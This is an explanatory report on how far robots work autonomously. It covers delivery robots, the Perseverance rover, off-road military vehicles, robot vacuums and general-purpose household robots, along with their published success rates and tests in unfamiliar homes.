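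Starship's robots now make about one in five grocery deliveries in Finland, so service there is arguably widespread. It is patchier elsewhere. Serve Robotics' robots can drive themselves along a pavement, but the company doesn't yet have enough paying work for them. It had deployed over 2,000 robots on American streets by the summer, but an average of only 792, including its indoor hospital robots, made deliveries each day in the second quarter (Serve Robotics, 2026). The company cut its revenue forecast because Uber Eats sent it fewer orders than expected. Its second-quarter revenue was $3.2 million, against $12 million in direct costs.

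### Perseverance on Mars

Mars is on average about 225 million km from Earth, so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way. *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* explains that this makes real-time control impossible. If an operator moved the rover 5 metres at a time and waited 25 minutes for each new picture, a 412-metre drive would take about 34 hours. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, drove that far in 4 hours 24 minutes on 19 June 2025, a record distance for one Martian day.

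People usually choose the destination and mark points along the way, typically no more than 100 metres apart. The rover finds its own path between them:

1. Two cameras side by side photograph the ground. A rock appears in a slightly different place in each image, and the computer calculates its distance as z = fb/d, where b is the gap between the cameras, f is their focal length in pixels and d is the shift in pixels.
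2. The software turns these distances into a grid of heights.
3. It lays many short candidate paths over the grid and ranks them by how rough they are and how directly they lead to the goal.
4. It checks the most promising paths in detail, to make sure that the rover won't tilt too far or scrape its belly on a rock.
5. The rover follows a safe path for a short distance and compares new images with old ones to measure how far it really moved, since wheels slip in sand. Then it repeats the process. If it finds no safe path, it stops and waits for instructions.

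For a given error in measuring the shift, the error in distance grows with the square of the distance. An error of 1 cm at 5 metres becomes 9 cm at 15 metres, which is about as far ahead as the rover looks for hazards, according to Semafor's *Mars rover reaches new milestone* (2025). This error is acceptable because the rover moves at about 2.6 cm per second. It takes almost ten minutes to cover 15 metres, and by then it has measured the same ground again from closer up.

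NASA wanted autonomous rovers because of the signal delay to Mars, but the delay doesn't explain when it got them, since it is the same for Curiosity and the newer Perseverance. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) reports that Perseverance had driven about 90% of its distance autonomously by its 1,312th Martian day, compared with about 6.2% for Curiosity. Perseverance has a second computer and a co-processor that speeds up image processing, so it can plan its next path while driving. Its mission also includes long drives between sampling sites, where autonomy saves the most time.

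People still pick Perseverance's overall route, Mark Maimone of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) told IFLScience (*Perseverance Just Completed a Marathon on Mars*). But in December 2025, Anthropic's Claude, an AI system that can interpret images, planned some routes in place of the human planners. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes one of those drives, which lasted two and a half hours.

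The rover can also avoid rocks despite a large error in its estimated position on the planet, because it measures where they are relative to its wheels. The error matters when people have marked a hazard on a satellite image, since the rover may be some distance from its calculated position. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* describes JPL's work on letting the rover correct this error itself. The main obstacle was matching pictures from orbit with pictures from the ground.

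The Mars rover Spirit got permanently stuck in 2009 because it drove into soft sand, and a map of heights doesn't show how firm the ground is. Perseverance has driven only about 36 km autonomously. By the formula used for cars, driving that far without a disabling accident shows only that such accidents are rarer than one every 12 km. NASA can accept this uncertainty because it would lose a rover to a mistake, but nobody would be hurt.

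### Underwater inspection vehicles

Radio hardly penetrates seawater, and sound carries too little data for live video, so an underwater vehicle without a cable, like a Mars rover, has to steer itself. Companies were using such vehicles for commercial seabed surveys by about 2000, often with a ship following. Rivière and Denain describe a recent small one, Hydrus, which costs about $45,000, dives to 300 metres and films pipes or cables for up to two hours. It moves at 1.5 knots (2.8 km/h). Open water contains few obstacles and almost no people, and the vehicle doesn't have to touch what it films. If something fails, it can usually float to the surface.

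The maker of Hydrus publishes no reliability figure, but Rivière and Denain infer that reliability is well above 99% because several organisations have used the vehicle for years. That inference seems too strong, since a customer might keep a vehicle that failed on one dive in twenty if it came back up each time and replaced a crew of divers.

### Fast driving off road

Years after its desert races, DARPA returned to rough terrain with a programme called RACER. DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* attributes the slow progress of off-road autonomy to the combination of complex terrain and the need to cross it at useful speeds. In one test at Fort Irwin, California, driverless vehicles made more than 55 runs among rocks, ditches, bushes and trees. They reached about 25 miles per hour but averaged only 10, based on the 246 miles in 24.6 hours reported in Manufacturing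 Business Technology's *DARPA Conducts Third Test of Off-Road Unmanned Vehicle*.

Structure clearly affects how fast a robot can drive. The winner of DARPA's 2005 race averaged about 19 miles per hour, almost twice as fast as RACER's vehicles, with much worse computers and sensors. But it mostly followed dirt roads, and DARPA had given it a file of nearly 3,000 points marking the route. RACER's vehicles eventually had to drive without satellite positioning or pre-mapped routes.

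Driving faster makes the same ground harder to handle because the vehicle must judge obstacles from farther away. For example, if a camera is h metres above the ground and d metres from the near edge of a ditch w metres wide, it can see only the top hw/d metres of the far side. From a height of 2 metres and a distance of 2 metres, it sees a full metre down into a ditch 1 metre wide. From 20 metres away, it sees only 10 cm down, which could easily be a harmless dip. A vehicle at 25 miles per hour needs about 21 metres to stop on loose ground, assuming a half-second reaction and braking at 4 m/s². It therefore has to decide whether to brake before it can see how deep the ditch is, while a slower vehicle could drive closer and look. Carnegie Mellon University's *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022) similarly describes systems that must make fast decisions with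 limited information.

People also had to intervene in the tests. Stuart Young, who managed the programme, said after the Fort Irwin runs that they had reduced interaction with the vehicles, but he gave no rate. Even with no interventions, 246 miles would be enough to show with 95% confidence only that they happened less than once every 82 miles. Inside Autonomous Vehicles reports that the next phase aimed for longer courses with fewer interventions.

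That phase added 12-ton tracked vehicles, and soldiers used one in an exercise at Fort Hood, Texas, in October 2025. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* reports that DARPA declared the software ready for military and commercial users in January 2026 and said the results fulfilled the promise of its 2004 and 2005 races. This was more than twenty years after a vehicle first finished one of those races, and the vehicles were ready for handover but not yet in regular service.

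### Speed, stopping, bystanders and position

The four kinds of robot differ most in how long they have to react:

| Robot | Speed | Time to cover 15 metres | Effect of stopping | People nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perseverance | 0.09 km/h | 10 minutes | Loses time | None |
| Hydrus | 2.8 km/h | 19 seconds | Usually floats up | Almost none |
| Starship robot | 6.4 km/h | 8 seconds | Usually harmless, except on crossings and ramps | Many |
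| RACER vehicle | 40 km/h | 1.3 seconds | Harmless in a test, dangerous under fire | Few |

Perseverance and RACER are the best pair for judging the effect of speed, because both drive over rough ground without roads or crowds and can stop during a test without hurting anyone. Speed probably doesn't explain all of the difference between them, though. Mars has no plants, so anything that sticks up there is solid, while a RACER vehicle has to work out whether tall grass hides a rock.

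Robots can enter service early even among bystanders, since Starship's robots had encountered millions of people before their first commercial delivery. Bystanders delay autonomy mainly when the robot is heavy or fast enough to injure them, or when it can't deal with a problem by stopping. Stopping is also less useful if it blocks someone's way.

All four can tolerate a position error of several centimetres because they travel or look without grasping anything, so comparing them with each other can't show how much that tolerance helped. Underwater work offers a better comparison, because vehicles that only film a pipe can work alone, while people still steer most of the machines that turn valves or cut cables in the same water.

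## Robot vacuum cleaners, a single chore in ordinary homes

Homes are among the least structured places a robot can work, yet autonomous home robots have been on sale since 2001, when Electrolux released the Trilobite vacuum cleaner. iRobot followed with the Roomba in September 2002 and had sold a million by 2004, according to Fortune's *The history of the Roomba* (2013). The Roomba was arguably in wide service by then, sixteen years before Waymo opened its driverless rides to the public. Its successors clean floors much better but still do almost nothing else.

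### How the first Roomba cleaned without a map

Joe Jones, one of the Roomba's inventors, built a floor-cleaning robot at MIT in 1989. It picked up simulated dirt at a demonstration but couldn't clean his apartment. Jones (2020) recalls in *Don't Fear the Robot* that he and a colleague proposed a cheap cleaning robot to iRobot in the summer of 1999 and got $10,000 and two weeks to build a prototype. The Roomba went on sale in 2002, three years after the proposal and thirteen years after the MIT demonstration.

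A person vacuums in rows and remembers which parts are done. A robot can do this only if it can work out where it is, and in about 2000 the sensors for that would have added over $1,000 to the Roomba's cost. The designers therefore made it clean without knowing its position. Jones describes the core of the program as two behaviours:

- **Cruise** always tells the motors to drive forward.
- **Escape** does nothing until the front bumper hits something. After a hit on the left it spins the robot to the right, and after a hit on the right it spins it to the left.

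When the two conflict, Escape takes priority. The robot's body is round and its wheels are on its diameter, so it can always turn in place to get away from an obstacle.

The finished product had a few more behaviours. VentureBeat's *Sweeping changes* lists spiralling, crossing the room, following walls and turning at random angles after a collision. Following walls takes the robot along edges that random crossings tend to miss. The robot turns away when sensors under its front edge stop detecting the floor, as at the top of a staircase. Engadget's *Hitting the Books* compares the robot to an insect that reacts instead of planning.

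Random driving wastes less time than one might expect. Suppose the robot cleans a strip w metres wide at v metres per second in a room of A square metres, and reaches every spot equally often on average. After t seconds it has missed about e^(−wvt/A) of the floor. With a strip 15 cm wide, a speed of 30 cm per second and a room of 20 square metres, perfect rows would take about 7 minutes. Random driving would cover 63% of the floor in that time, 95% in 22 minutes and 99% in 34. Early Roombas took longer in real rooms because they went over some areas more often than others.

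Driving three to five times as much was worthwhile to save $1,000, provided the battery lasted. An ordinary vacuum cleaner draws about 1,400 watts, which would have drained the robot's battery in about a minute. Jones's team instead used a rotating brush, like the one in a hand-pushed carpet sweeper. The team added a three-watt vacuum only after people in a focus group learned that the robot had none and halved the price they would pay.

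### Why missed patches and collisions were acceptable

A robot vacuum that runs every day can clean a patch it missed the day before. If every run misses a random 10% of the floor, only 0.1% goes uncleaned for three days in a row. A single run therefore doesn't have to be thorough, although repetition doesn't help with places the robot can't reach, such as the gap behind a sofa. A missed patch also doesn't spoil the rest of the floor, whereas one failed step can ruin a 50-step chore.

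The robot was designed to find obstacles mainly by bumping into them. A 3 kg robot moving at 30 cm per second has about 0.14 joules of kinetic energy, less than 1/400 of a Starship delivery robot's. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) puts the maximum damage at a few hundred dollars per robot on average, and notes that the owner can clean by hand if the robot breaks down. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes that people often consider it not worth the effort to prove that a robot vacuum's software behaves as intended, because there are no safety issues. Like the makers of delivery robots, iRobot therefore needed little safety evidence before it could start.

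### What later models added

iRobot's later milestones come mostly from shadmanazad's *Roombas* (2025), a student's short history of the product. Other companies were earlier with some of these features, including Neato with laser mapping.

| Year | Step | New ability it needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | First Roomba | Detecting contact and drops |
| 2004 | Roomba returns to a charging base | Finding the base by its infrared signal |
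| 2010 | Neato XV-11 maps with a laser and cleans in rows | Tracking its own position while building a map |
| 2015 | Roomba 980 maps with a camera | Matching the same visual features from different places |
| 2018 | Roomba i7+ keeps its map between runs and empties its own bin | Recognising a floor plan it has seen before, and docking precisely |
| 2021 | Roomba j7+ avoids cords and pet mess | Recognising kinds of object from floor level |
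| 2025 | Roborock Saros Z70 picks up socks and paper | Grasping, carrying and putting down objects |

Laser mapping came to robot vacuums eight years after the Roomba, largely because sensors took that long to become cheap enough for a household appliance. Robots in laboratories could already build maps when the Roomba came out.

A robot vacuum with a camera can find its position from the corner of a picture frame without identifying the frame, but to avoid a cord, it has to distinguish the cord from a pattern in the rug. Robot vacuums' mistakes were usually harmless. A false alarm, for example, left only a small patch of dirt. The main exception was failing to recognise a pet's mess, which the robot could then spread through several rooms.

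Docks mostly reduced the owner's work. Colin Angle, then iRobot's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the lack of a charging base had severely limited the first Roomba's autonomy, because the owner had to find it when it stopped and carry it back. Current docks do much more than charge the robot. The one for the $1,200 Roomba Max 875 empties the robot, washes its mop in hot water and refills its tank, as Davis (2026) reports in *iRobot's New Roombas Can Clean Carpets 3x Deeper Than Older Models*. These jobs are fairly easy to automate because the manufacturer designs both the dock and the robot, which makes the dock a structured environment within an unstructured home.

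### Getting stuck

It is hard to establish how often robot vacuums need rescuing. *Using Online Customer Reviews to Classify, Predict, and Learn* (Honig, Bartal and colleagues, 2022) classified 8,306 Amazon reviews of robot vacuums, collected between late 2018 and early 2020, and found that 43% described a failure. Problems with completing the task, such as getting stuck or not returning to the dock, were among the most common.

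This doesn't mean that 43% of robots failed, let alone 43% of runs. People with strong opinions are more likely to write reviews, and the researchers also counted complaints about price and colour as failures. Many owners were happy despite the problems. Across all the household robots in the study, 24% of five-star reviews described a failure.

Laboratory tests produce clearer figures but cover fewer robots. The *Roborock Saros Z70 Robot Vacuum Review* (2025), from the testing company RTINGS, found that this model avoided 73% of obstacles on bare floor and never needed rescuing there. On carpet, it avoided only 33% and had an intervention rate of 17%. It never touched imitation pet mess, but it often got stuck on USB cables and jammed its brushes on a tasselled rug. RTINGS chooses such obstacles because they are hard for robots, so the robot should do better in a tidy home.

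Other reviewers of the same model found different weaknesses. nextpit reports that the robot reliably avoided cables but ran into table legs almost every time. Results seem to depend a lot on the particular cables, furniture and floors, so a single test can't show how often the robot would need rescuing in homes in general.

### Structure supplied by householders

Owners reduce these failures by clearing the floor first. Hereid (2022) writes in *Why household robot servants are a lot harder to build* that users know they must remove cables and small furniture. Rodriguez describes in *We Tried It* how she picks up her cat's dozen or so toys before she vacuums or mops.

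Clearing the floor for a robot vacuum is the same kind of work that Amazon pays its floor monitors to do. A warehouse operator can arrange the site once and spread the cost over hundreds of robots, but a householder has to clear the floor before each run. If that takes five minutes a day, it adds up to 35 minutes a week, which may be longer than vacuuming once by hand. Daily runs will leave the floor cleaner, and some of the clutter would have needed picking up anyway, but the robot may not save much time.

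Having to tidy also limits how much autonomy owners want. One woman interviewed for *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home* (2023) had a robot vacuum that could clean without supervision, but only after she had prepared the room. She didn't want a robot to choose when to start, because she would have to "run around and get all the stuff away".

Willingness to do this work seems to affect how people judge the robot. Honig and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of 1,740 reviews, in which Carames and colleagues looked at owners who had to solve a problem with their robot vacuum. Owners who had a positive experience were willing to change their behaviour or surroundings, even when the fix didn't work, while those who had a negative experience were unwilling to.

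### Vacuum cleaners with arms

The Saros Z70 was supposed to do some of this tidying itself, using a folding arm that can lift up to 300 grams. It cost $2,600 when Rose reviewed it in *Roborock Saros Z70 Review*. When the camera recognises a sock, a ball of paper or a slipper, the arm should pick it up and take it to a storage box or a shoe area. Roborock still added some structure by printing codes on the sides of the box to help the robot find it.

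In RTINGS's tests, the robot detected 27% of the objects it should have been able to handle, picked up 78% of those it tried to, and put 79% of those in the right place. Together, these rates imply that it would put away about 17% of the objects. Rose ran more than 40 trials at home with paper balls and the occasional sock, and the robot put only one paper ball in the box. It usually picked the paper up, carried it to within 18 inches of the box and dropped it on the floor. It never moved a slipper successfully.

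Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Tidying Tasks in Robotic Vacuum Cleaners*, tested the Z70 20 times with each of seven objects. It succeeded in all 20 trials with crumpled tissue, 10 with a slipper, 4 with a toy car and none with toy bricks, a food container, a towel or a textbook. The researchers work for Samsung, a competitor of Roborock, and several of the objects were not on Roborock's list of things the arm can handle. The tissue and the slipper were on the list, and the Z70 succeeded in 30 of the 40 trials with them.

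That 75% matches a Geekspin reviewer's estimate and is far above RTINGS's result. The Samsung team told the robot through its app to pick something up, whereas RTINGS also counted objects that the robot never detected. TechRadar's *Roborock Saros Z70 review* similarly found that the arm worked well under remote control but could do little autonomously. The arm's hardware can therefore do more than the software can reliably make it do. Roborock planned software fixes for June and July 2025, so later versions may do better, but the arm still failed with half of the slippers when the Samsung team did its work that October.

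The arm also makes the robot a worse vacuum cleaner. It takes up space that a similar model uses for a larger dustbin and a better brush, and each movement uses about 1% of the battery. Rose found that the Z70 cleaned less well than Roborock's earlier models, one of which cost $1,000 less. A company that kept adding tools to a robot vacuum so it could do more chores would keep running into this problem.

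Samsung's own prototype pushes objects along the floor instead of grasping them, using two hinged plates that unfold from its front. It succeeded in all 140 trials, including those with the towel and the textbook. The task was much easier than real tidying, since the robot pushed each object half a metre across an open hard floor, with no carpet or corners. Pushing can clear a patch of floor for cleaning, but it can't put objects away.

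Dreame, another Chinese manufacturer, said in January 2026 that it would start selling a vacuum with an arm later that year. Engadget's *Dreame's robot vacuum with an arm is back at CES 2026* (2026) says it can lift up to 500 grams. The vacuum can also attach cleaning tools to its arm, but TechRadar's *I just watched a robot vacuum pick up a brush* called it a little slow and clunky in a demonstration.

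### Stairs

One of the two approaches manufacturers have taken to stairs is to carry the vacuum cleaner between floors. Eufy's MarsWalker is a separate tracked carrier that takes a vacuum cleaner up or down the stairs and releases it on the next floor, according to Vacuum Wars' *The Rise of the Stair-Climbing Robot Vacuum*. It doesn't clean the stairs, and eufy calls cleaning them a separate challenge.

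Roborock's Saros Rover climbs stairs by itself on two legs with wheels at the ends, and Roborock says it cleans each step on the way. The company showed a prototype in January 2026. The robot still had no price or sale date when it appeared at a Berlin trade fair in September (Ben, 2026, *Vom Pool bis zur Treppe*). That month, a Tom's Guide reporter saw a robot climb and clean a staircase in three minutes (*I just watched a robot vacuum actually climb stairs*).

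One climb isn't enough to tell how often such a robot falls. Failures matter more on stairs than on a flat floor, because a robot that falls downstairs can hit someone or break.

### The home or the range of tasks

The Saros Z70 vacuums and tidies in the same rooms with the same sensors, so the two jobs can be compared fairly directly. On RTINGS's bare floor it vacuumed without needing rescue but detected fewer than half of the objects it was supposed to pick up. The surroundings were equally unstructured for both jobs, so the difference must come mainly from the tasks. When vacuuming, the robot can drive around a sock, but to tidy the sock away it has to identify it, grip it and determine where it belongs.

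How well a robot vacuum works still depends on the home. The Z70 did worse on carpet at both jobs, and owners remove many of the hardest obstacles before their robots start. The success of robot vacuums therefore shows only that a robot can work in a prepared home. Rodney Brooks, another co-founder of iRobot, predicted in 2018 that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its clutter and stairs, would not be demonstrated even in a laboratory before 2026.

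Even in a home that was easier to get around, a robot vacuum cleaner could not wash dishes or fold shirts. Hereid points out that these chores involve fragile, soft or irregular objects, and that an arm becomes less accurate when mounted on a moving base. The Roomba's main skills, covering a floor and escaping from obstacles, help very little with either problem.

Jones argues that successful robots do one valuable task with existing technology at a competitive price, citing the Roomba, Kiva's warehouse robots and Husqvarna's lawnmower. He had an interest in the argument because he was selling a single-purpose weeding robot at the time, but the vacuum cleaners support it. The range of tasks is the larger barrier. Developers of many-task robots are trying to overcome it with general-purpose arms and software instead of a separate machine for each chore.

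## General-purpose household robots and what they can do in 2026

A general-purpose household robot would do many chores with the same arms, cameras and software. By late 2026, such robots could fold towels, make beds and tidy rooms in homes they had never entered, but in the largest test in unfamiliar homes they finished only 56% of their jobs. NEO, a humanoid that American households can order, still depends on people who steer it remotely.

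### The PR2 and its towels

In 2010, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley programmed the PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, to fold towels. *Cloth grasp point detection based on multiple-view geometric cues* (2010) describes their software, which found the corners of a cloth from its shape, so colours and patterns didn't matter. The robot picked up a towel from where it had fallen on a table, regrasped it several times, folded it and added it to a stack. It succeeded in all 50 trials with single towels it hadn't seen before, taking an average of about 25 minutes per towel.

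Nobody controlled the robot during the trials, so they can fairly be called a first demonstration of autonomous towel folding. After fifty successes in a row, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 6%. The PR2's main limitations were its speed and the narrow range of tasks it could do. Software that looks for the corners of a rectangle doesn't help a robot handle a cup, and when the Berkeley group moved on to clothes the next year, it tested seven articles. Engineers would have had to write new software for almost every chore.

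### From camera images to movements

Most developers now train one large model on many tasks, called a robot foundation model, and then adapt it to a particular job. The most common kind, a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest household tasks starts from a foundation model. They also cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, in which an adapted foundation model matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks.

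Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, has published unusually full descriptions of its models. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, explain how the model of that name controls a wheeled robot with two arms:

1. The model receives pictures from the robot's cameras, two of them on its wrists, along with the positions of its joints and an instruction such as "clean the bedroom".
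2. It writes the next small job in words, such as "pick up the pillow".
3. It produces a short burst of target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and speeds for the wheels. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in ten rounds until they form a plausible movement.
4. Simple controllers drive the motors towards these targets, updating them 50 times a second. Then the model looks again.

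If o is what the robot observes, ℓ the instruction, s the small job and a the movements, the model learns

p(a, s | o, ℓ) = p(s | o, ℓ) × p(a | o, s)

The instruction affects the robot's movements only through the small job the model chooses, so a robot that wrongly chooses "open the oven" may still carry out that job well. The split helps because the two halves can learn from different data. Pictures and text from the web help the model choose what to do next, while recordings from other robots help it move.

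The random start in step 3 is useful because there is often more than one good way to move. If half the recordings reach around a vase on the left and half on the right, a model that learned the average would hit the vase. To avoid this, engineers mix each recorded movement a with random noise w as τa + (1 − τ)w, where τ is between 0 and 1, and train the model to predict the direction from the noise to the recording. When the model starts from fresh noise, the robot usually reaches around one side of the vase or the other.

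In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist says the usual way to teach a robot a task is for someone to teleoperate it through the task hundreds of times and for engineers to train a model on the recordings. A robot that was teleoperated during training can still count as autonomous later.

To train π0.5, Physical Intelligence used about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots in about 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from sources including fixed arms, laboratory robots and the web. How much more data household robots need is disputed.

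General AI models such as chatbots can't yet replace this training. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that these models manipulated objects far better by using a vision-language-action (VLA) model than by controlling the arm directly. A VLA model supervised by a general model did worse than the VLA model alone, although the best supervisors closed most of the gap and helped with tasks that the VLA model couldn't do by itself. Better general models will therefore probably help robots decide what to do sooner than they help them move.

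### Physical Intelligence's tests in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robot put items in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink, with ten trials of each task. Most tasks took two to five minutes, and the robot chose the steps itself. It did well in all three homes, but the scoring gave partial credit. A robot that put half of the dishes in the sink, for example, scored about 50%. Rivière and Denain add that the robot often failed on the first try.

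A second experiment tested how the number of training homes affected performance. The researchers trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, then tested them in mock rooms that were not in the training data. They kept the number of training examples constant, so only the variety changed. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms.

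This is encouraging for transfer to new rooms, since training in the room where the robot would work hardly improved its score. It also means that most of the remaining failures had some other cause, such as a poor grasp, and training in more rooms won't necessarily fix them. The other training data also mattered, since models trained only on recordings from wheeled robots did much worse, even with recordings from the test rooms.

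The company next widened the range of tasks and began to make use of its failures. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that trains on bad recordings as well as good ones. People rate the quality of each recording from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes. When the robot is working, its instructions include "quality: 5" and "mistake: false", which steers it towards the good examples. Adding poorer recordings could make the model worse at folding laundry if they had no labels, but with labels the model kept improving.

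The researchers gave π0.7 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had never seen, and it followed far more of them than earlier models did. They report success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They say their dataset is so large that they can't be sure which tasks are really new.

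π0.7 can't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer if someone simply tells it to. But a person can talk it through the job, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". A robot that needs a coach for every step isn't autonomous. The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train the part of the system that chooses the next small job. After that, the robot did five such tasks by itself about as well as it had with the coach, and nobody had to teleoperate it through any of them.

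In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that customers upload recordings of their task and the company adapts a model to it. This suggests that the models usually still need data from the job they are going to do. Later that month, the company had no revenue and investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion, according to Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026).

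### Folding laundry and using keys

Folding has the best published success rates of any household task, partly because a towel is much the same in every home. The rates Rivière and Denain collected vary a lot by item. The last column is calculated as if failures were independent.

| Item | Developer | Success per item | Chance of folding 20 without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napkins | DYNA Robotics | 99.4% | 89% |
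| Towels, for businesses | DYNA Robotics | 99% accepted | 82% |
| T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence | 95% | 36% |
| Harder items, such as jeans | Physical Intelligence | 75% | 0.3% |

DYNA's napkin figure comes from a 24-hour run in which its robot folded more than 850 napkins without human intervention, at about 60% of a person's speed. The figure corresponds to about five failures, which is so few that the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.4%. The run is still much better evidence than a short video.

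DYNA reported folding more than 200,000 towels in three months at a commercial laundry. This is about 90 an hour around the clock, compared with about 35 an hour in the napkin run, so DYNA either used several robots or had made them much faster. About 2,000 towels would have failed inspection. A laundry can send these back, and it handles so many identical towels that a robot that can fold only towels is worth having.

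A household laundry basket is much more varied. Physical Intelligence's robot, running the earlier model π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, but someone had to button the shirts first. The robot is about five times slower than a person on towels, at least ten times slower on jeans, and about twenty times slower on a T-shirt that starts inside out. Rivière and Denain argue that speed matters less at home because the owner can do something else while the robot works. This is convincing for laundry, but less so for clearing a table before the next meal.

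Success falls further when the job needs precision. Physical Intelligence tried tasks from the "Robot Olympics", a list of challenges devised by the roboticist Scientific American interviewed, and its robot succeeded about 52% of the time on average. The robot took about five times as long as a person to turn a key in a lock. It oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned those particular locks. A Google DeepMind robot laced shoes successfully 70% of the time after 2,000 demonstrations, but only 40% of the time on a messier version of the task, even after 3,000.

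The inventor of the Robot Olympics was impressed because he had expected its tasks to need a sense of force, and the robot did them by sight alone. Most of the tasks took less than nine hours of new recordings. π0.7 later came close to specialist models on several of them, including a peanut butter sandwich and an inside-out shirt, without any extra training for the task. This makes each new skill much easier to add, but a general model that only matches the specialists doesn't make the robot more reliable.

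### Figure's test in 30 homes

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published a larger test in September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), said the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and used its robots there without any new training. The robots, which ran a model called Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels.

腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report, says the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys in a room, or fold a towel completely and place it in a basket. Partial completion counted as a failure, as did any safety intervention by a person. Figure checked that the toys, towels and bedding in the test had not appeared in its recordings of the three chores. The robot had practised these chores in other places, so the test measured transfer to new homes and objects, not to new tasks.

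The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to another Chinese report, 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Sampling error alone gives a range of about 52% to 61%, and the real range is wider because trials in the same home aren't independent. If all three chores had this success rate, a robot that tried each once a day would complete all three on only 18% of days.

This looks much worse than Physical Intelligence's results, but much of the difference may come from the scoring. Suppose a robot has a 96% chance of putting away each toy in a room with 14 toys. It would score 96% on average with partial credit, but it would clear the whole room only 56% of the time. An owner would probably rate the robot somewhere between those two numbers, since one toy left on the floor is a minor nuisance.

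Figure also tested a model with the same design that was trained on the same recordings of the three chores, but not first on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human behaviour. That model succeeded in 9% of trials. The comparison is good evidence that robots can learn something useful about homes from recordings of people's movements. Figure says Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, the equivalent of 2,100 people recording at once.

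Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, judges that the trial results fall well short of dependable housework. To succeed 99% of the time, the robots would have to fail about 44 times less often. The trials also don't count as autonomous service, because somebody must have been ready to intervene.

Robots fail at 88% of household tasks on average, according to Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*). This average depends heavily on which tasks are included, and it came out five months before Figure's test, so it can be correct without contradicting a 99% success rate on towels.

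### Epoch AI's ratings for six chores

Rivière and Denain rated six chores for Epoch AI in February 2026. For each chore they looked at the success rate and kinds of failure, speed compared with a person, cost and practical limits, and transfer to new places and objects. They then placed it in one of five stages:

- **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
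- **Validated in lab:** robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world on a limited scale.
- **Production deployment:** robots do it commercially and have proved their economic value.

None of the six chores reached the last two stages.

| Chore | Rating, February 2026 | Main gap at the time | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
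| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Whole recipes, and learning new ones from a few examples | π0.7 peels and slices vegetables, and learns to use an air fryer from coaching |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Accurate pouring, unfamiliar plants and pots | Better hands, but no comparable test |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | One robot that handles dishwasher, cupboards and surfaces | π0.7 follows short sequences of jobs in unseen kitchens |
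| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Removing the bag from an indoor bin and closing it | π0.7 replaces the bag in a bin |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Commercial use with the full range of clothes | Helix 2.5 folds towels in 30 unseen homes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Success on the first try | Helix 2.5 makes beds and picks up toys in the same homes |

There is now a good case for moving cooking up one stage. In February, people still peeled and cut the ingredients for the best cooking robots, and no robot had learned a new recipe by building on skills it already had. Coaching π0.7 to use an air fryer is a step towards learning recipes this way, although heating a sweet potato is much simpler than making pasta with a sauce.

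The trash rating is less clear-cut. Replacing the bag fills part of the largest gap, but Epoch's chore also includes closing the bag and carrying it to an outdoor bin. A one-armed robot from Loki Robotics has carried bags out of a building, using the lift, at about a tenth of human speed. Its makers said many unusual cases needed teleoperation. Most of the required abilities therefore exist, but on different robots.

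The September results add support for the existing laundry and tidying ratings but don't raise them. Both chores would reach pilot deployment if a robot did them unaided for ordinary customers, so a higher rating depends on what the robots now in people's homes do by themselves.

### What households can buy or hire

Makers' videos are a poor guide to what household robots can do autonomously. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked the labels on ten of them in October. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as showing an autonomous robot, one was partly labelled, and five had no such label. The last, from 1X, could not be checked because it had no captions. Viewers cannot tell whether the robot in an unlabelled video is autonomous.

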